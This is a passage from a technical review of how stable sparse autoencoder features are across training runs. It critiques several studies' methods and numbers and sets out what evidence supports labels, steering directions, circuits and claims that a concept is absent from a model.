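The first term is the average error of the individual SAEs, and the second is how much their reconstructions differ. The ensemble therefore improves on a typical SAE only to the extent that their reconstructions differ, so it uses instability rather than reducing it.

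An ensemble is also equivalent to one much larger SAE. Eight TopK SAEs with 64 active latents each form an SAE with 512 active latents per token. This larger SAE contains up to eight copies of each stable latent, plus all the unstable ones. Two such ensembles can look very consistent by best-match cosine because even a latent that appears in only 30% of runs has a $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, chance of appearing in at least one of eight.

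### Checking that the runs really converge

Sharing part of the training setup across runs can raise their agreement without improving the features. The shared centroids are one example, and starting every run from the same transferred SAE would be another. A shared data order can have the same effect and is easier to overlook. In Brzozowski and Chung's ablation on Pythia, TopK SAEs that started with the same decoder still ended 0.112 apart, more than half the 0.200 between SAEs with random starts, presumably because they were trained on the activations in a different order. The main reseeding experiments kept the order fixed, so their results may overstate how well fully independent runs would agree.

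Brzozowski and Chung propose starting the runs from different decoders and plotting the distance between the decoders throughout training. If the data determine the directions, the distance should start high and fall. The experiment cannot show convergence if the distance starts at zero. A complete test should also give each run its own data order and, for an archetypal SAE, its own centroids, computed from a different sample of activations.

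If a method forced every SAE to choose its directions from the same short list, any two runs would agree well even on meaningless data. To check for this effect under a strong constraint, one also needs to measure the agreement between two untrained dictionaries that satisfy the constraint. For the archetypal SAEs with random $W$, the starting distance of 0.88 corresponds to an average cosine of only 0.12, so the constraint alone did not make them agree.

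The comparison with an ordinary SAE should also use the same number of live latents and a similar explained variance, since a smaller dictionary alone can raise the share of latents that match across runs. Even then, if runs from different initializations converge, that shows only that the data and the training recipe together determine the directions. For example, an ordered SAE that blends the same two features in every run would pass all of these tests.

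## What stability says about a feature's reliability

Experiments give some support for trusting a latent that reappears in nearly every run and ignoring one that appears only once. However, a latent can be wrong in every run even if it is stable, and unstable latents can still be useful.

### Switching latents off

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much stable and unstable latents contribute in their main GPT-2 SAE. They set the activations of $N$ randomly chosen stable latents to zero and measured explained variance. They did the same with $4N$ unstable latents, using more because these fire less often. To measure the effect on prediction, they put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and recorded the next-token loss. They repeated each random draw ten times.

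Removing the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both far more. Since only about 1,600 latents are unstable, the stable latents removed numbered at most about 400, less than 5% of the roughly 8,550 stable latents.

Firing frequency does not explain the difference, because the unstable group has four times as many latents and fires about 1.6 times as often in total. Firing strength may explain much of it. If a latent's decoder vector has length one, removing the latent when it fires with strength $f$ adds roughly $f^2$ to the squared error. A latent that fires three times as strongly therefore adds about nine times as much error, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that very strong activations are more common among stable latents. The drop in explained variance may largely reflect this difference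 in strength. The rise in next-token loss is better evidence, because a strong activation could have little effect on later layers.

A latent may also be stable because it contributes a lot to the SAE's output. Training corrects a latent's direction more strongly when errors in that direction increase the loss more, so latents that contribute a lot should end up with well-determined directions, whether or not they represent anything a person would recognise.

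Averages over ordinary web text are a poor measure of how much a rare latent matters. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2. The average loss rises by only 0.00002, too little to notice. Someone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour may care about that token, so a small average effect is not a good reason to discard an unstable latent.

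Stable and unstable latents also get different descriptions. Among descriptions that predicted activations fairly well, the word "substring" occurs in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4% and 32%. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy. Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", and stable ones more often respond to phrases and meanings. The wording of a description is still a poor way to judge a single latent, because stable latents outnumber unstable ones by more than six to one in this sample. As a result, about 65% of the descriptions containing "substring" belong to stable latents.

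### Good descriptions of random networks

Stable latents also have more accurate descriptions, but an accurate description is weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes after randomising the models' weights in several ways (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, these SAEs had similar description and reconstruction scores to SAEs trained on the real models. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomised models as a baseline and measuring how abstract features are.

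The activations of a transformer with random weights still identify each token, so a latent that fires only on the word "lock" can have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing about locks.

The scoring can be lenient too. In Gerasimov and colleagues' test, a language model reads a latent's description and predicts which of 14 passages activate the latent. Two contain the latent's strongest activations, ten come from importance sampling, and two are random. If importance sampling favours passages that activate the latent, as it normally does, a model that always answers "yes" scores at least 86%, which is higher than the average for either their ordinary or their pooled SAEs.

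Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and measured their stability. Descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, leaving mostly unstable ones. Measuring stability therefore revealed a problem that the description scores did not show.

There is good reason to distrust an SAE with very few stable latents, but a stable latent does not necessarily reflect something the network learned. SAEs are trained on activations, and even a random network's activations contain some regularities that come from the text. If commas make up 5% of tokens, SAEs trained on a random network may well devote a latent to them in every run. One could check a stable latent by looking for a latent that fires on the same tokens in an SAE trained on a random network. If there is one, the original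 latent's stability is not evidence of learning.

### A correct direction that never fires

High stability by decoder cosine means that different runs learned similar directions. Bal tested whether even a correct direction is enough to make a latent reliable, using a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22 of them. Because the true directions are known, Bal could match each of the 22 features to the latent with the closest decoder direction. Bal presented each feature alone, checked whether its latent fired, and then switched the latent off. *Ablation specificity* is the resulting drop in that feature's output divided by the average change in the other features' outputs. A value near 1 means that the latent affects its own feature about as much as the others.

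One SAE, with 4 active latents, had a match with a cosine of at least 0.9 for all 22 features, but two of the matched latents (9%) never fired in 500 presentations of their feature. In a deliberately degraded SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 (77%) never fired.

The abstract wrongly describes the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.9 threshold. That figure is 17 of 22 and counts every best match, however poor. Bal identifies only one of the seventeen, with a cosine of 0.92, as having passed. In a later, fully repeatable run, 3 of the 18 features (17%) that passed in the degraded SAE had latents that never fired. The good SAE again had 2 such features out of 22. The same settings had previously recovered only two or three of the 22 features on average, so the degraded SAE was much less degraded in this run.

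All five inactive matches in the later run have the same cause. In the toy model, features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions. Latent 78 lies along their shared axis and fires whenever feature 1 is present, but never for feature 8. The audit matches features by cosine without regard to sign, so it counts both as recovered by latent 78.

With signed cosines, latent 78 would score −0.9997 against feature 8, so it would not count as a match. Bal writes that the SAE learned a single latent for the shared axis. But the SAE could also contain a latent that has a cosine of +0.99 with feature 8 and does fire. Matching on absolute cosine would still select latent 78, because its absolute value is slightly higher. The 9% is therefore mostly a reason to keep the sign when matching.

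The latent with a cosine of 0.92 is a more serious problem. Its direction is fairly good, but it repeatedly fails to rank among the top $k$ latents. The later run had a borderline case of this kind, with a cosine of 0.924. It counted as recovered but inactive on Windows and as not recovered on Linux, because the two builds of the same software round numbers differently.

The inactive latents also have a causal effect, because their directions still work for steering. Switching them off does nothing, since they are already off. But when Bal pushed the model in the direction opposite to latent 78's, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other features' outputs changed on average.

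The evidence from a real model is limited. Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 small, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with the estimated direction was at least 0.5. One of those seven latents never fired, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of such latents that never fire runs from under 1% to 58%. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, compared with 134 in the good toy SAE, though the difference may be partly due to rough estimates of the concepts' directions.

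None of these tests compares SAEs across seeds, so we don't know how often a *stable* latent fails to fire.

### Errors that every run repeats

A latent can also be reproducible because every run makes the same mistake. Let $g$ be a feature's true direction, $d_s$ the direction that run $s$ learns, and $\bar d$ the average of $d_s$ over all possible seeds. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

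$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_s - g\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar d - g\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_s - \bar d\rVert^2 .$$

The first part is bias and the second is variance. For two independent runs $s$ and $s'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_s - d_{s'}\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_s - \bar d\rVert^2 ,$$

which does not contain $g$ at all. Comparing seeds therefore measures the variance and cannot detect the bias, however many seeds one trains.

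*Feature absorption* is a likely source of bias. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words starting with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the component for the initial letter, the general latent can stay off whenever "lion" appears, so one fewer latent is active. The same sparsity pressure acts in every run, so the L latent could have nearly the right direction each time but consistently fail to activate on "lion".

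The L1 penalty causes another shared error by shrinking activations. Bal measured this in the toy model by keeping the latents that an L1 SAE had selected for each input and re-optimising only their activations. The activations rose by 22.5% on average, so the SAE had underestimated them by about 18%. In a TopK SAE, the average activation hardly changed. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable type that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, but they presumably underestimate activations in much the same way in every run.

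Finding errors like these requires either changing their cause, such as the activation function, the sparsity or the dictionary size, or checking the latent against something outside the SAE. For the L latent, a list of words starting with L would be enough.

### The same function from different directions

*PhysSAE* claims roughly the reverse, that a function can be stable even when directions are not. The researchers trained three small networks to solve each of six differential equations, such as the heat equation, and then trained three SAEs on each network. After one-to-one matching, features from SAEs on the same network had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, and 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Best matches between random directions would average about 0.27 for dictionaries of this size (512 latents in 128 dimensions), so the SAEs agreed little better than chance. Weak sparsity (about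 77 to 141 active latents per input) and short training (at most about 1,200 steps) may partly explain the low agreement.

The researchers then chose the latent whose activation best tracked a physical quantity, such as how steeply the temperature changes, and subtracted its contribution from the network's hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, z_k\, d_k .$$

Here $z_k$ is the latent's activation, $d_k$ its decoder direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the intervention. The subtraction leaves in place everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which is an advantage over replacing $h$ with the SAE's output. The network's final layer is linear, with weights $W_{\text{out}}$, so at position $x$ and time $t$ the output changes by

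$$\Delta u(x,t) = \alpha\, z_k(x,t)\,\big(W_{\text{out}}\, d_k\big).$$

They measured *causal localisation* as the smallest share of all positions and times that contains 80% of this change. This share averaged 32% for the SAE latents and 59% for principal components, the main axes along which the activations vary. They conclude that localisation is a property of the network and does not depend on any particular SAE.

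The factor $W_{\text{out}}\,d_k$ is the same at every position and time, so the change follows the pattern of the latent's activations, and the decoder direction only sets the overall size of the change. Localisation measures where a latent fires, so it can easily hold even when decoder directions do not match.

The evidence for its stability is also weak. The researchers compared localisation across networks trained from different seeds, whereas the directions failed to match across SAEs trained on the same network. They report a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads printed with the averages range from 0.11 to 0.33, possibly because these include differences between physical quantities. By the paper's definition, the chosen latents were slightly less localised on average (by 0.03) than control latents with similar mean activation.

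A random network would be a useful control here too. The strongest correlation between a latent and a physical quantity was 0.95, for $x - 30t$, in a network whose solution had an error of 95%. The researchers infer that the network had learned the equation's basic invariant even though it could not solve the equation. But $x$ and $t$ are the network's inputs. If $x$ runs from −1 to 1 and $t$ from 0 to 1, then $x - 30t$ has an absolute correlation of 0.998 with $t$ alone, and an untrained network could easily have a latent that tracks $t$.

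Different latents could plausibly still serve the same function, because SAEs trained from different seeds often share subspaces without sharing directions. One could test this directly by taking three SAEs trained on one network, finding the latent in each that represents the same physical quantity, and comparing where those latents fire and the effects of removing each one.

### Whether the field should require consistency

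Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of features. They think of finding features as dividing activation space into categories, which can be divided again into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes to see which suits the task.

The best argument for this view is that success on many tasks can be measured directly. If someone wants to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, they can measure whether the removal works. It does not matter that another SAE would have used different latents.

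Instability becomes a problem when researchers use latents to explain a model. Using one SAE, they might attribute an answer to a latent for Einstein, and using another, to latents for scientists and Germany. Both explanations could fit the inputs tested so far and still make different predictions about new ones. Defenders of the pragmatic view can rightly reply that researchers should test those new inputs, which would settle more than retraining the SAE. But without a second SAE, researchers might not know there was a rival explanation to test.

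Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be an essential criterion for evaluating SAEs, partly because some SAEs are trained on private data. If a hospital trains an SAE on patient records and publishes only the dictionary and its descriptions, outsiders cannot read the passages that activate each latent. Agreement between independent training runs would then make the descriptions more credible.

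But the outsiders would have to trust the hospital's claim that the runs were independent, and the check would not detect a bias shared by all runs. Making consistency a target could also favour methods that merely limit how much SAEs can differ, or that reconstruct the activations less well.

A reasonable compromise is to require researchers to report the stability of each latent they rely on, without requiring every SAE to reach a high average stability. Even a few retrainings would show which conclusions depend on one particular run, though a stable latent can still be incorrect.

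### What each kind of claim needs

To support a label, researchers need to show that the latent fires on the concept and rarely fires on anything else. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages can hide how often a description fails in ordinary text. The description of Paulo and Belrose's court-citation latent was right 86.5% of the time in such a test. If the error rate is the same for both kinds of passage and the latent is active in 1% of ordinary passages, only about 6% of the passages that the description picks out would activate the latent. Anyone using a latent as a detector should also collect examples of the concept independently, because choosing only passages where the latent fires would hide absorption. Stability helps here mainly by suggesting that another team could find the same latent.

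A **steering direction** needs much less from the SAE. The latent does not have to fire naturally or reappear in another run, because one can save the vector and keep using it. The vector is useful if adding it changes the intended behaviour more than adding random vectors of the same length does, without too many side effects. Bal recommends testing separately for monitoring and steering, since a latent can be useless for one and work well for the other. Anyone who transfers the vector to another model through a stitch and retrains it should test it again, because its direction may have changed.

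Stability matters more for a **circuit**, a proposed chain of features through which a model produces some behaviour. If a circuit contains five latents, each with an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all five will reappear in 24% of runs. Failing to find them all again would not refute the circuit, since the second SAE may divide the same information differently. But researchers should be able to build a circuit from the second SAE that predicts the same effects of interventions. They also need to test the latents together, because Bal's method of presenting one feature at a time cannot show how features interact. Subtracting a latent's contribution from the original activation, as in *PhysSAE*, avoids mixing the latent's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error.

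The absence of a concept from a model is the hardest claim to support. Not finding the concept in one SAE is weak evidence, because another run or a larger SAE may contain interpretable latents that this one lacks. Training more SAEs helps only if the latent appears reasonably often. Eight independent SAEs would all lack a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.5 only 0.4% of the time, but this rises to 66% for a latent with a probability of 0.05.

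A better way to test whether a model represents a concept is to collect inputs that clearly involve it and train a probe on the model's raw activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present whether or not any SAE has a latent for it. If the probe fails, the model may still represent the concept in a form the probe cannot detect, or only on other kinds of input. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing all of a model's features might one day let researchers verify that the model will never lie. That would require a complete list, and agreement between SAEs cannot show that a list is complete.
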